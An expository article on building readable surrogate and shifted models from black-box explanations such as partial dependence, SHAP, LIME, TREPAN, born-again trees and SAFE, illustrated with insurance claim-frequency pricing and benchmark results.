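# Simplifying a black-box model from its explanations: methods and reliability

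## What it means to simplify a model from its explanations

Simplifying a black-box model, one too large for people to read, means using explanations of its predictions to build a small model that they can read. For example, an insurer might predict how many claims each driver will file in a year with a gradient boosting machine, a model that adds up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. Chevalier and Côté (2024) report in *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* that actuaries increasingly use such models because they predict better than generalized linear models (GLMs), the profession's traditional tool. But they are harder to read than a GLM, whose prediction is a fixed function of a weighted sum of features, with weights that people can inspect directly. This is a problem for the insurer because the law in most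 jurisdictions requires it to document its pricing model for a regulator.

The insurer needs a price table. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) builds the claim-frequency part of one for a public portfolio of 183,999 motor policies. It simplifies a boosted model of 793 trees into a GLM whose possible predictions all fit in 96 rows, one for each combination of sex, age group, distance limit and region. The predicted claim frequency for a young man is 3.88% with a limit of 8,000 km in the lowest-risk regions and 12.45% with no limit in the highest-risk region. Multiplying the frequency by the expected cost of a claim gives the technical price. The table also makes objections easy to raise. For example, sex is one of its columns, and EU rules from 2012 bar insurers from using it in a commercial tariff.

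Regulators will look at more than a readable table. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, has guidance for rating plans that rest on tree-based models. Its *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) lists what a state reviewer may need to know about them, and its *Model Review Manual* (2025) describes how a state can request a technical review of an insurer's rate model. An insurer may therefore be able to file the trees themselves and answer the questions. It may still want the GLM for practical reasons. According to *Surrogate Models*, a Society of Actuaries newsletter article, some policy administration software is already set up for GLMs, while a machine learning model often needs new infrastructure and expertise.

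### Terms

The *black box* is the complex model that someone wants to simplify. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user. The insurer's trees are a black box, even though the insurer owns all of them, because their logic is too long to follow. An *explanation output* is whatever an explanation method returns about the black box: an effect curve, a set of attributions, a rule, or an internal feature of a neural network.

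A *surrogate* is a simpler model that an analyst fits to the black box's predictions. *Explaining Any ML Model* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2022) states that the target is the complex model's output, not the true outcome. A *shifted model* is a new model that an analyst trains on the original task, with recorded claims as the target, after using explanation outputs to change its features or data. It is meant to take over the decisions from the black box. "Shifted model" is not a standard phrase. The nearest published usage is probably in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), where "model shifts" are the changes that follow when a developer retrains the same kind of model on new data, without using explanations.

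Papers use the word "surrogate" inconsistently, so readers have to check which target the simple model was fitted to. Henckaerts and colleagues call their GLM a surrogate but fit it to the recorded claims, so it is a shifted model by the definition above. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, also retrain on the task, using a method called SAFE, but they call the black box itself the surrogate.

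The target determines which question an analyst can answer with the simple model. Renftle and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A surrogate helps an analyst understand how the filter separates spam from other mail. If the analyst instead wants to know what separates spam from other mail in the training data, they could fit a simple model without a black box. A shifted model is an attempt to answer this second question using some information from the black box. A surrogate can therefore be an excellent copy of a bad model, and a shifted model whose predictions differ from those of its black box may be more accurate.

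Four properties come up throughout the evaluation of such models:

- *Accuracy* is the agreement of a model's predictions with the true outcomes.
- *Fidelity* is the measured agreement of the simple model's predictions with the black box's predictions on a stated set of inputs.
- *Faithfulness* is wider: the simple model gives the same outputs as the black box, and gives them for the same reasons.
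- *Stability* is how little the simple model changes when someone reruns the procedure with other seeds, samples or settings.

A simple model can have high fidelity without being faithful to the black box. Suppose that in the insurer's data young drivers own nearly all the powerful cars and rarely drive anything else. The black box predicts more claims for young drivers, while the simple model predicts more claims for powerful cars. The two agree on almost every recorded policy, so fidelity is high, but they will disagree about a sixty-year-old with a powerful car. One partial check is "internal fidelity", which *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes as the similarity between the feature attributions of the surrogate and those of the black box.

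Other papers define these words differently. In *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), faithfulness means that the two models' predictions agree as much as possible, which is fidelity in the list above. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls a surrogate $g$ "faithful" only if it equals the black box $h$ on every input in the domain of interest, $g(x) = h(x)$, and contrasts this with empirical fidelity. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) calls an explanation method unstable when a small change to the input substantially changes the explanation. It treats this as a separate failure from an explanation built on one population no longer holding on another.

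### The steps

Most procedures follow the same order, although some skip a step or merge two.

1. **Freeze the black box.** Developers often retrain deployed models periodically on new data. Unless the analyst fixes one version, the simple model may end up describing a model that nobody uses any more.
2. **Choose the data.** These are the inputs on which the analyst will query the black box. They may be the training data, a fresh sample or artificial cases, and every later fidelity figure depends on them.
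3. **Compute the explanation outputs** on those inputs.
4. **Convert the outputs into features, groups or rules.** In the motor portfolio above, the data distinguish six kinds of region. Henckaerts and colleagues' procedure, maidrr, merged them into four because the black box's average predictions for the merged regions were close.
5. **Fit the simple model.** If the target is the black box's predictions, the result is a surrogate. If the target is the recorded outcomes, the result is a shifted model.
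6. **Test it** for accuracy and fidelity on data that played no part in the fitting, and for stability by running the procedure again.

The simplest surrogate model can be built without explanation outputs. The Society of Actuaries article describes building one by training the black box, computing its predictions on a new dataset, and training an interpretable model to reproduce those predictions.

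Converting explanation outputs is easiest when the features already mean something to a reader. Renftle and colleagues separate two difficulties. *Approximation* means finding a simpler function that stays close to the black box. *Translation* means relating the quantities the black box computes with to attributes people can perceive and name. Age and region need no translation, so for an insurer nearly all the difficulty is approximation. Translation is needed for pixel values and neural network activations. A decision tree over thousands of pixels would either copy an image classifier poorly or be almost as complicated as the classifier.

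### Partial dependence

Partial dependence (PD) is the black box's average prediction as one feature takes each of its values in turn while the other features keep their observed values. For a black box $f$, a feature $j$ and a value $v$, with $n$ rows of data,

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(v,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\big),$$

where $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for everything in row $i$ except feature $j$.

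In an invented example, a black box predicts claims per 100 policies a year from the driver's age group and the engine's power. For young drivers, it predicts 24 claims with a high-power engine and 12 with a low-power one. For older drivers, it predicts 9 and 6. The data consist of three policyholders.

| Policyholder | Observed features | Prediction | Prediction with age set to young | Prediction with age set to older |
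|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | young, high power | 24 | 24 | 9 |
| B | older, high power | 9 | 24 | 9 |
| C | older, low power | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The averages of the last two columns are the PD values, 20 for young and 8 for older. An analyst building a price table would conclude that the two age groups need separate rows. If the values had been 8.1 and 8.0, one row would have been enough.

The gap of 12 is an average. Switching from older to young adds 15 claims for A and B but only 6 for C, because in this black box youth matters more when the engine is powerful, which statisticians call an interaction. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, recommends plotting the curves of individual cases next to the PD curve, since a divergence between them often indicates an interaction that the averaging has removed.

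When features are correlated, setting one of them to every value in every row creates combinations that do not exist, and the PD curve includes predictions for them. *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) gives the example of a high vehicle age for a brand-new car model. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE) avoid most of this problem. The analyst cuts the feature's range into short intervals. Using only the observations in each interval, the analyst moves the feature from the lower end to the upper end and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up these averages along the range gives the curve. Each step stays close to real cases, but the curve still describes one feature at a time.

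### SHAP values

A PD curve describes a feature across the whole dataset. A SHAP value describes one prediction: it is a feature's share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. The rule for dividing the difference comes from Shapley's work in game theory on splitting a joint payoff among players. Write $v(S)$ for the average prediction when the features in the set $S$ take the values of the case in question and the remaining features take their values from the data rows. With $p$ features in all, the share of feature $j$ is

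$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the average prediction when feature $j$ joins a set of features whose values are already fixed. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the features could join.

Policyholder A's age and power can be fixed in two orders. The average prediction over the three policyholders is 13. Fixing age first raises the average to 20, the PD value for young, so age adds 7. Fixing power first raises the average to 14, and fixing age then raises it to 24, so age adds 10. The share of age is the mean of 7 and 10, which is 8.5. The same calculation for the other entries gives the following table.

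| Policyholder | Prediction | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of power | Sum (prediction minus 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | +8.5 | +2.5 | +11 |
| B | 9 | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| C | 6 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −7 |

The Shapley values for a prediction always add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. In one of Henckaerts and colleagues' motor portfolios, the boosted model predicted 0.1417 claims on average and 0.2847 for an invented high-risk driver, so that driver's Shapley values sum to 0.1430. Insurance regulators are also learning about the method. Sheh (2026), in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, introduced it at an NAIC book club meeting, speaking in a personal capacity.

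Turning SHAP values into a price table takes extra work. B and C are both older drivers, but the share of age is −5 for one and −3.5 for the other because it also depends on the car. A table needs one entry per age group, or one per combination of age and power, so the analyst has to summarize the values or model the interaction. Versions of SHAP also differ in how they fill in the remaining features, which can change the shares when features are correlated.

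*Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations* (LIME) explain single predictions more directly. The analyst generates many artificial cases, queries the black box on them, gives more weight to those that resemble the case of interest, and fits a small linear model to the black box's predictions. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The linear model may not match the black box, even on the case it is supposed to explain. In Hall's test on simulated data, the black box predicted 0.30 for one case, while the LIME model used to explain that prediction gave 0.47.

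### Global and local simplification

LIME simplifies a black box around one case, whereas the insurer's table has to cover every applicant. *Fairwashing* (2019) formally distinguishes local from global explanations, both of which are interpretable predictors derived from the black box. A global explanation is derived using a set of instances, and can be a decision tree that approximates the whole model. A local explanation uses a single instance, and can be a linear model that approximates the black box well near that instance.

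Global simplification is harder than local simplification. ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, warns that surrogates often fail to fully capture non-linear relationships and interactions among many features. An analyst can add terms or branches to the surrogate until it does capture them, but this makes it harder to read. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that reducing coverage, the part of the input space that the surrogate has to describe, eases this trade-off between fidelity and complexity. That option is of limited use to the insurer, which needs one tariff for all its drivers, while each local model is good for only one driver. An analyst can still use local outputs to help build a global model, by computing SHAP values for thousands of policies and looking for patterns in them.

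Hybrid models fall between the two. They use an explicit routing rule to send some cases to a readable component and the rest to a black box. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes versions that balance accuracy and complexity against the fraction of cases the readable component handles.

### Engineering surrogates and the ancestry of the method

Engineers use "surrogate" to mean a model that stands in for a simulation. Simulating airflow around a wing, for example, can take a great deal of computation, so they train a model on a limited number of runs and query that model instead. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, distinguish this data-driven emulator from the simplified, interpretable proxy used in explainable machine learning. The emulator has to be fast and accurate,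 and is often a black box itself. Their survey is largely about applying explanation methods to such emulators.

The interpretable kind began with attempts in the 1990s to extract rules and trees from trained neural networks. The best-known result is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, which approximates a network with a single decision tree. Model compression followed in a 2006 paper by Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, and distillation in a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Henckaerts and colleagues summarize both techniques as using a large, slow model's predictions as labels to train a compact, fast one. The purpose was to run models where memory and time were limited, so the compact model could be as hard to interpret as the original.

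An interpretable surrogate is trained on the same labels, but people must be able to read the result. Explanation methods developed alongside surrogates. Partial dependence (Friedman, 2001), LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) all describe a black box without replacing it. SAFE and maidrr, both from 2020, use such descriptions to build a new model. Each uses the black box's effect curves to choose where to divide a feature's range or which categories to merge, and the analyst then trains an ordinary regression model on the regrouped data.

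## Fitting a simple model to the black box's predictions

The simplest surrogate is built without explanation outputs and can be a small tree, a rule list or a linear model. The Society of Actuaries article points out that the analyst only has to fit two models and that the process is easy to explain to people with no data science background. Computing explanation outputs first takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if the resulting simple model is better than one built without them.

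### The objective

For a black box $f$ and query inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$, the analyst looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(g(x^{(i)}),\, f(x^{(i)})\big) + \lambda R(g).$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the class of models under consideration, such as all decision trees. The fidelity loss $L$ measures how far the simple model's prediction is from the black box's, and the penalty $R(g)$ counts the features that make the model hard to read, such as leaves, rules or non-zero weights. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loss. If $L$ is 1 when two classifiers disagree and 0 otherwise, $R$ counts leaves and $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra leaf is justified only if it reduces disagreement by at least one percentage point. An insurer with room for 96 rows in its price table could instead cap the number of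 leaves at 96 and minimize the loss alone.

Standard tree software only approximates the minimum loss, because it picks one split at a time and never revisits earlier ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that analysts could run exact solvers for small trees and rule lists on the black box's predictions instead of the true labels. Any remaining loss on the query inputs would then come from the size limit, not from a poor search.

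### Predictions or outcomes as the target

A surrogate learns about the world only from the black box's predictions. Whether this helps or hurts depends on how noisy the outcomes are and how inaccurate the black box is.

Suppose that the recorded outcome for an input $x$ is $m(x) + \varepsilon$, where $m(x)$ is the true expected outcome and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero. The black box predicts $m(x) + b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is its error. Under squared loss, the best value for a leaf of a tree is the mean of the labels in it. With bars for averages over the $n$ rows in the leaf, the two targets give

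$$\text{outcomes: } \bar m + \bar\varepsilon, \qquad \text{predictions: } \bar m + \bar b.$$

If the noise terms are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the first value has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, which shrinks as the leaf gains rows. The second has a squared error of $\bar b^2$, which does not shrink with more rows.

The invented black box from the previous section predicts 24 claims per 100 policies a year for young drivers with high-power engines and 6 for older drivers with low-power ones. Suppose the true rates are 22 and 8, and the simple model has one leaf for each group.

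| Group | Policies | True rate | Black box | Recorded rate | Error when fitted to predictions | Error when fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, high power | 100 | 22 | 24 | 28 | +2 | +6 |
| Older, low power | 10,000 | 8 | 6 | 8.12 | −2 | +0.12 |

In the small group, the surrogate is closer to the truth. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, the recorded rate for 100 policies has a standard deviation of about 4.7, so a recorded rate of 28 is not unusual. In the large group, the standard deviation is about 0.3, and the surrogate copies an error from the black box that fitting to the recorded claims would have corrected. For young drivers with high-power engines, the black box's predictions and the recorded claims are equally accurate targets at 550 policies.

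The black box was also trained on recorded claims, and if it overfitted them, its predictions $b(x)$ still contain part of their noise.

An analyst can check in advance how much it matters whether a simple model is fitted to the outcomes or to the black box's predictions. For a linear model fitted by least squares, or a tree whose splits are fixed, the model fitted to outcomes equals the surrogate plus the same kind of model fitted to the black box's residuals $y - f(x)$. In the table, the residuals average 4 and 2.12. Adding them to the surrogate's predictions of 24 and 6 gives 28 and 8.12, the predictions of the model fitted to outcomes. If the model fitted to the residuals is close to zero everywhere, the two targets give nearly the same predictions on those rows.

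The Society of Actuaries article used French motor liability data to compare a GLM fitted to outcomes, a boosted-tree model built with the XGBoost library, and a surrogate GLM fitted to XGBoost's predictions. XGBoost and the ordinary GLM had similar root mean squared errors, but XGBoost had a lower mean absolute error, and the surrogate's results were nearly identical to XGBoost's. The article presents this as evidence in favor of surrogates, but the evidence is weak because XGBoost had little advantage over the ordinary GLM for the surrogate to reproduce. Most motor policies also have no claims in a year, so a model can lower its mean absolute error just by predicting less for every policy.

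Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that some surrogates matched a neural network closely but predicted the true outcomes worse than linear models trained directly on the data. This may be because a surrogate can capture, say, 95% of the variation in a network's predictions while the other 5% contains everything that made the network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh also proposes a linearity score, which measures how well a linear model can reproduce a network.

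### Which inputs to query

Training rows are the easiest inputs to use for fitting the simple model, but the black box is most likely to have memorized noise in them. Held-out rows avoid this problem. Both kinds of rows describe real cases but are limited in number. Artificial inputs are unlimited, and labeling them with the black box takes only computing time.

Artificial inputs can also separate the effects of features that almost always occur together in the data. If young drivers own nearly all the powerful cars, as in the earlier example, an analyst can query the black box about sixty-year-olds with powerful cars to find out whether it relies on age or power. Its predictions correctly show how the black box treats these drivers, but they may be badly wrong about the drivers' actual claims, because the training data included almost no claims from such drivers.

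However, a small tree may use its few leaves on cases that never occur. Poyiadzi and colleagues query a toy black box on a grid covering the whole range of the data, but warn that they do so only for illustration. With 20 features at ten levels each, a full grid would have $10^{20}$ points. Hall notes that the samples LIME generates can contain a large proportion of unrealistic cases, which distort the fitted model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines the fidelity term over a stated "use set" of inputs, which makes the choice of inputs explicit. For the insurer, the use set would be the drivers likely to apply.

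### TREPAN and model extraction

Recorded data run out quickly as a tree grows. After four even splits, 1,000 rows leave about 60 in each branch, and the next split has to be chosen using only those rows. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* applies TREPAN to neural networks. TREPAN avoids this shortage by querying the network for more labels wherever the tree needs them.

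1. Label the training rows with the network's predictions and start with a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf with the most to gain. Its score is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those cases on which tree and network disagree. A leaf that 40% of cases reach, with 5% disagreement, scores 0.02. A leaf that only 5% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.025 and goes first.
3. Generate artificial cases that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, until at least 1,000 real and artificial cases are available, and label the new ones with the network.
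4. Split the leaf. TREPAN allows "$m$-of-$n$" conditions, such as "at least two of: young driver, high-power engine, no distance limit".
5. Stop splitting a leaf when nearly all its cases very probably belong to one class, and stop the whole tree at 15 internal nodes.

TREPAN creates artificial cases by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. This ignores correlations between features and, like partial dependence, can produce combinations that do not exist.

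Craven and Shavlik compared the resulting trees with trees from two algorithms that learn from the true labels, C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which also uses $m$-of-$n$ splits. All figures are percentages on test data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
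| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees learned from true labels on all four tasks, and the differences were statistically significant on all but the promoter task. TREPAN's trees were also small. On the protein-coding task, its tree had 10 internal nodes, while C4.5's had 155. This is the best evidence here for using predictions as the target, but TREPAN also had more labels, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of less noise from the benefit of more data. The results also show that accuracy and fidelity can differ. On the promoter task, TREPAN's tree agreed with the true labels slightly more often than with the network it was imitating.

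Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, sample more realistic inputs from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training inputs. This mixture can preserve some of the correlations between features. For each leaf, the algorithm draws inputs directly from the part of the mixture that satisfies the leaf's conditions. An older method by Breiman and Shang draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that fall outside the leaf, so few remain for leaves deep in the tree.

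Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one the same split-by-split procedure would build from unlimited data. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so a tree that is too small to approximate the black box well will be a poor copy even with unlimited data.

In 12 comparisons on classification, regression and control tasks, their trees had higher fidelity than trees from CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm. For a random forest trained on prostate cancer data, their tree matched the forest's predictions with an F1 score of 0.900, against 0.818 for CART. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.) On breast cancer data the gap was much smaller, 0.957 against 0.945. The extra queries did not make the tree fully repeatable, since separate runs still produced different splits.

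Their main example also shows the problem with ignoring outcomes. The black box was a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features and was trained on only 404 patients. Its F1 score against the true outcomes was 0.24, so a tree that reproduced the forest perfectly would still be of little use for finding patients at risk.

Language models can now choose the queries and write the surrogate. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) compared a language model's surrogates for 32 clinical models with an analyst's. The language model's runs took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls. On average, its surrogates differed from the clinical models by 0.126 in log-odds (a factor of about 1.13 in the odds), and the analyst's by 0.186 (a factor of about 1.20). The language model's surrogate had the higher $R^2$, the share of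 variation reproduced, for 28 of the 32 models. Neural networks were the hardest to copy, with an average gap of 0.269, although the researchers had expected tree models to be harder.

### Choosing the class and size

A linear model misses every interaction that the analyst has not added by hand. A tree can represent interactions, but it approximates a smooth curve with steps. According to Hall, features that appear high up and often in a surrogate tree are probably important to the black box, and features directly above or below each other may interact. He tested this on simulated data in which four features mattered and eight were noise, and those four appeared prominently in the surrogate tree. But he warns that few theoretical guarantees connect such a tree to the black box, and recommends always reporting an error measure with it.

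Rule lists and decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules, are often as easy to read as trees. In Bastani and colleagues' tests, they had lower fidelity than a tree with 31 nodes, perhaps partly because the rule-learning software required the analyst to cut continuous features into bins. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, binning turned 4 inputs into 28 and probably encouraged overfitting.

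More complex black boxes need more flexible surrogates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) trained neural networks of increasing complexity on five datasets and fitted local surrogates to them. The $R^2$ of linear surrogates fell most steeply, and ordinary trees also fell behind. Neural decision trees, which replace each hard threshold with a gradual transition, kept much higher fidelity, but they are harder to read because a case no longer follows a single path to one leaf. Hall mentions a milder compromise by Hu and colleagues, which puts a small linear model in each leaf of an ordinary tree.

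### Fidelity depends on the region

A simple model can match the black box well in one region and badly elsewhere. Suppose a black box predicts $6 + (a - 50)^2/50$ claims per 100 policies for a driver of age $a$. This gives 24 claims at age 20, 6 at age 50 and 24 at age 80. Between ages 20 and 30, a straight line that starts at 24 and falls by one claim per year of age stays within 0.5 claims of the black box's predictions, but at age 80 the same line predicts −36 claims. If all ages from 20 to 80 are equally common, the best straight line for the whole range is flat at 12 claims and explains none of the variation.

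Poyiadzi and colleagues measured this effect on toy data. They trained a neural network on two interlocking crescents of points, picked one case, and drew 2,000 points from circles of different sizes around it. They fitted a logistic regression, a linear model for classification, to the network's predictions in each circle. The regression's agreement with the network rose as the circle shrank, then levelled off. One feature's weight was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. They repeated the fit 500 times at each radius on fresh samples of 200 points, and the average weight again changed sign, so the reversal was not due to chance in one sample.

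A surrogate's fidelity depends on its size as well as the region it covers. In another toy example, a seven-leaf tree agreed with the black box on 92% of a grid covering the whole range of the data. On a smaller region, a tree of the same size could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could reach 92%. On a diabetes dataset, smaller regions also tended to allow higher fidelity and, to some extent, fewer non-zero weights.

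Fitting the surrogate to a narrower region does not guarantee a good fit. Hall's three LIME models, each fitted around a single case, had $R^2$ values of only 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40. The Society of Actuaries article warns that a surrogate may be close to the black box on one subset of the data and inaccurate on another, so a good average fit over a wide region does not guarantee a good fit throughout it. An insurer could report fidelity separately for each age group and geographic region, and mark the groups where the surrogate is unreliable, as *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends.

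### Exact copies of tree ensembles

A single decision tree can exactly reproduce the predictions of some tree ensembles. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) take a forest that classifies by majority vote and compute the smallest tree, measured by depth or number of leaves, that gives the same output for every possible input.

Each split in the forest compares one feature with a threshold. Together the thresholds cut the input space into boxes, and the forest's output is constant inside each box. For example, three thresholds on age and four on engine power give $4 \times 5 = 20$ boxes. To find the best tree for a region, the algorithm tries each threshold that could split it, finds the best tree for each of the two smaller regions, and keeps the best split. A region whose boxes all have the same class becomes a leaf. The algorithm stores each solution for reuse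 and skips splits that cannot improve the result. Finding the best tree is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even checking whether a given tree matches the forest is NP-hard.

A single tree that exactly reproduces a forest can be harder to read than the forest, because it has to spell out the different ways the vote can go, which the forest stores compactly. For example, nine trees that each ask one yes-or-no question about a different feature have 18 leaves in total. A single tree that reproduces their majority vote needs 252 leaves, because it has to follow each sequence of answers until five votes agree.

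Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten runs per dataset.

| Dataset | Forest, all trees together | Exact tree with least depth | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
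| FICO (credit risk) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

For three of the six datasets, the exact tree with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest. For the breast cancer dataset, this tree had 890 leaves, too many for it to be useful as an explanation.

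Many of those leaves describe cases that do not occur, such as a pregnant man, because an exact tree has to reproduce the forest's output for every possible input. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned each split that had no training rows on one side, which reduced the average number of leaves from 567 to 33. Average accuracy on test data went from 80.4% to 80.3%. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on all the training rows, but it is no longer guaranteed to agree on other inputs.

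The insurer's boosted model would be much harder to compile. It has 793 trees and predicts a rate, so an exact copy would need at least one leaf for every distinct rate it can predict. Even for a model with ten small trees, finding the exact copy with the fewest leaves took an average of 23 minutes on the breast cancer data, and computing time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version still guarantees an exact copy, but not the smallest one. On the same data, it took about a second and produced 48% more leaves.

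*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a related approach by Emine and colleagues (2025) that keeps the ensemble but removes some trees and reweights the rest. A solver looks for an input on which the smaller ensemble and the original disagree, adds it as a constraint, and repeats until no such input exists. Two follow-up studies from 2026 require agreement only on plausible inputs, which allows them to remove more trees. The result takes less computation to run, but it is still an ensemble that people may be unable to read.

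### A surrogate that is itself a boosted ensemble

Some surrogates start out too complex to read. In *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, Zhao and Ma (2025) wanted to explain AutoGluon's forecasts of daily sales for 70 store-department combinations at Walmart. AutoGluon automatically combines statistical and neural forecasting models. They trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, to reproduce its forecasts, because LightGBM predicts well and a fast algorithm computes SHAP values for trees. Applying a different attribution method directly to AutoGluon had given them unstable results.

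The SHAP values therefore explain LightGBM, which approximates AutoGluon. LightGBM also uses its own features, such as calendar dates and rolling averages, so its attributions may refer to quantities that AutoGluon does not use in the same form.

Zhao and Ma tested the explanations by adding an artificial price effect to the data and retraining the surrogate. The SHAP values for price had a correlation of 0.961 with the added effect. This is good evidence that the procedure can recover one simple effect, but Zhao and Ma caution against extending this result to the original features or to interactions. The surrogate also followed AutoGluon less closely for series with erratic sales.

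When the two models disagree, the average forecast plus the SHAP values equals the surrogate's forecast, not AutoGluon's. Zhao and Ma offer an optional correction that multiplies every SHAP value by the same factor so that the total matches AutoGluon's forecast. Suppose the average forecast is 100 units, the surrogate predicts 110, and its SHAP values are +6 for price and +4 for the day of the week. If AutoGluon predicts 95, the factor is −0.5, and the corrected values are −3 and −2. Both features now appear to reduce sales, although nobody has examined how AutoGluon uses either of them. Zhao and Ma acknowledge that the correction has no theoretical support.

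## Building the simple model from feature-effect curves

SAFE and maidrr use the black box's partial dependence (PD) curves only to group the values of each feature. They then fit the simple model to the recorded outcomes, so both produce shifted models rather than surrogates.

A GLM that treats age as a number has to change the predicted claims by the same factor for every extra year, but actual claims might fall steeply until age 30 and then hardly change. If the analyst cuts age into groups, the GLM can give each group its own level. But every extra group leaves fewer claims for estimating each level, so the analyst needs a way to choose the cuts.

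Some errors in the black box do less harm with this method than with a surrogate. Suppose the black box predicts 20% too many claims for every driver under 25. A surrogate would copy that error. But with this method, the PD curve would still drop at 25, so the analyst would split age in the right place, and the GLM would estimate the claim rate for young drivers from their recorded claims.

### How SAFE works

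Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues (2019), in *SAFE ML*, introduced SAFE, which is short for Surrogate Assisted Feature Extraction. It has five steps:

1. Train an accurate black box on the outcomes.
2. For each numerical feature, compute the PD curve and cut the feature at the curve's change points, the places where its level shifts.
3. For each categorical feature, compute the PD of each category. Merge categories with similar values by hierarchical clustering, which builds larger groups out of smaller ones.
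4. Replace each feature with yes-or-no features that record which interval or merged category a case belongs to.
5. Fit a simple model, such as a logistic regression, to the recorded outcomes.

Change-point methods come from the study of time series. A common version approximates the curve with a step function and adds a fixed penalty for every step, so a higher penalty gives fewer cuts.

Gosiewska and colleagues tested SAFE on 500 artificial cases with two features. The outcome depended on the first feature through a step function with jumps at −3 and 2.5. The second feature had 40 categories that formed three groups. SAFE cut the first feature into three intervals and recovered the three groups almost exactly. A logistic regression on the original features classified 73.6% of cases correctly, the black box 96.0%, and a logistic regression on the SAFE features 97.6%. This last model could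 be more accurate than the black box because it had far fewer parameters to estimate. But these data suited SAFE unusually well, since the true relationships were steps and groups.

ResponsibleML's *Simplify your model* (2021), a walkthrough from SAFE's developers, uses a random forest as the black box to predict whether hotel guests will cancel a booking. The forest's PD curve for the week of arrival is lowest from week 22 to week 39, roughly June to September, and SAFE divides the year into five seasons. SAFE also merges three types of deposit into two, "deposit" and "no deposit". In all, 26 features become 22.

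The walkthrough measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random cancelled booking above a random kept one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The plain logistic regression scored 0.6 on the training data and 0.5 on the test data, and the one with SAFE features scored 0.68. ResponsibleML does not state which data the 0.68 refers to, or what the random forest scored, so the example illustrates the transformations but gives limited evidence of their benefit.

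### SAFE's benchmarks

Gosiewska and colleagues also tested SAFE on six classification datasets, two of them artificial. They fitted a logistic regression and a classification tree to each dataset, with and without SAFE features, and measured accuracy and AUC. The model with SAFE features beat the plain one in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The two exceptions were the accuracy and AUC of the logistic regression on blood donation data. The SAFE model also beat the black box, an XGBoost model, in 14 of 24 comparisons.

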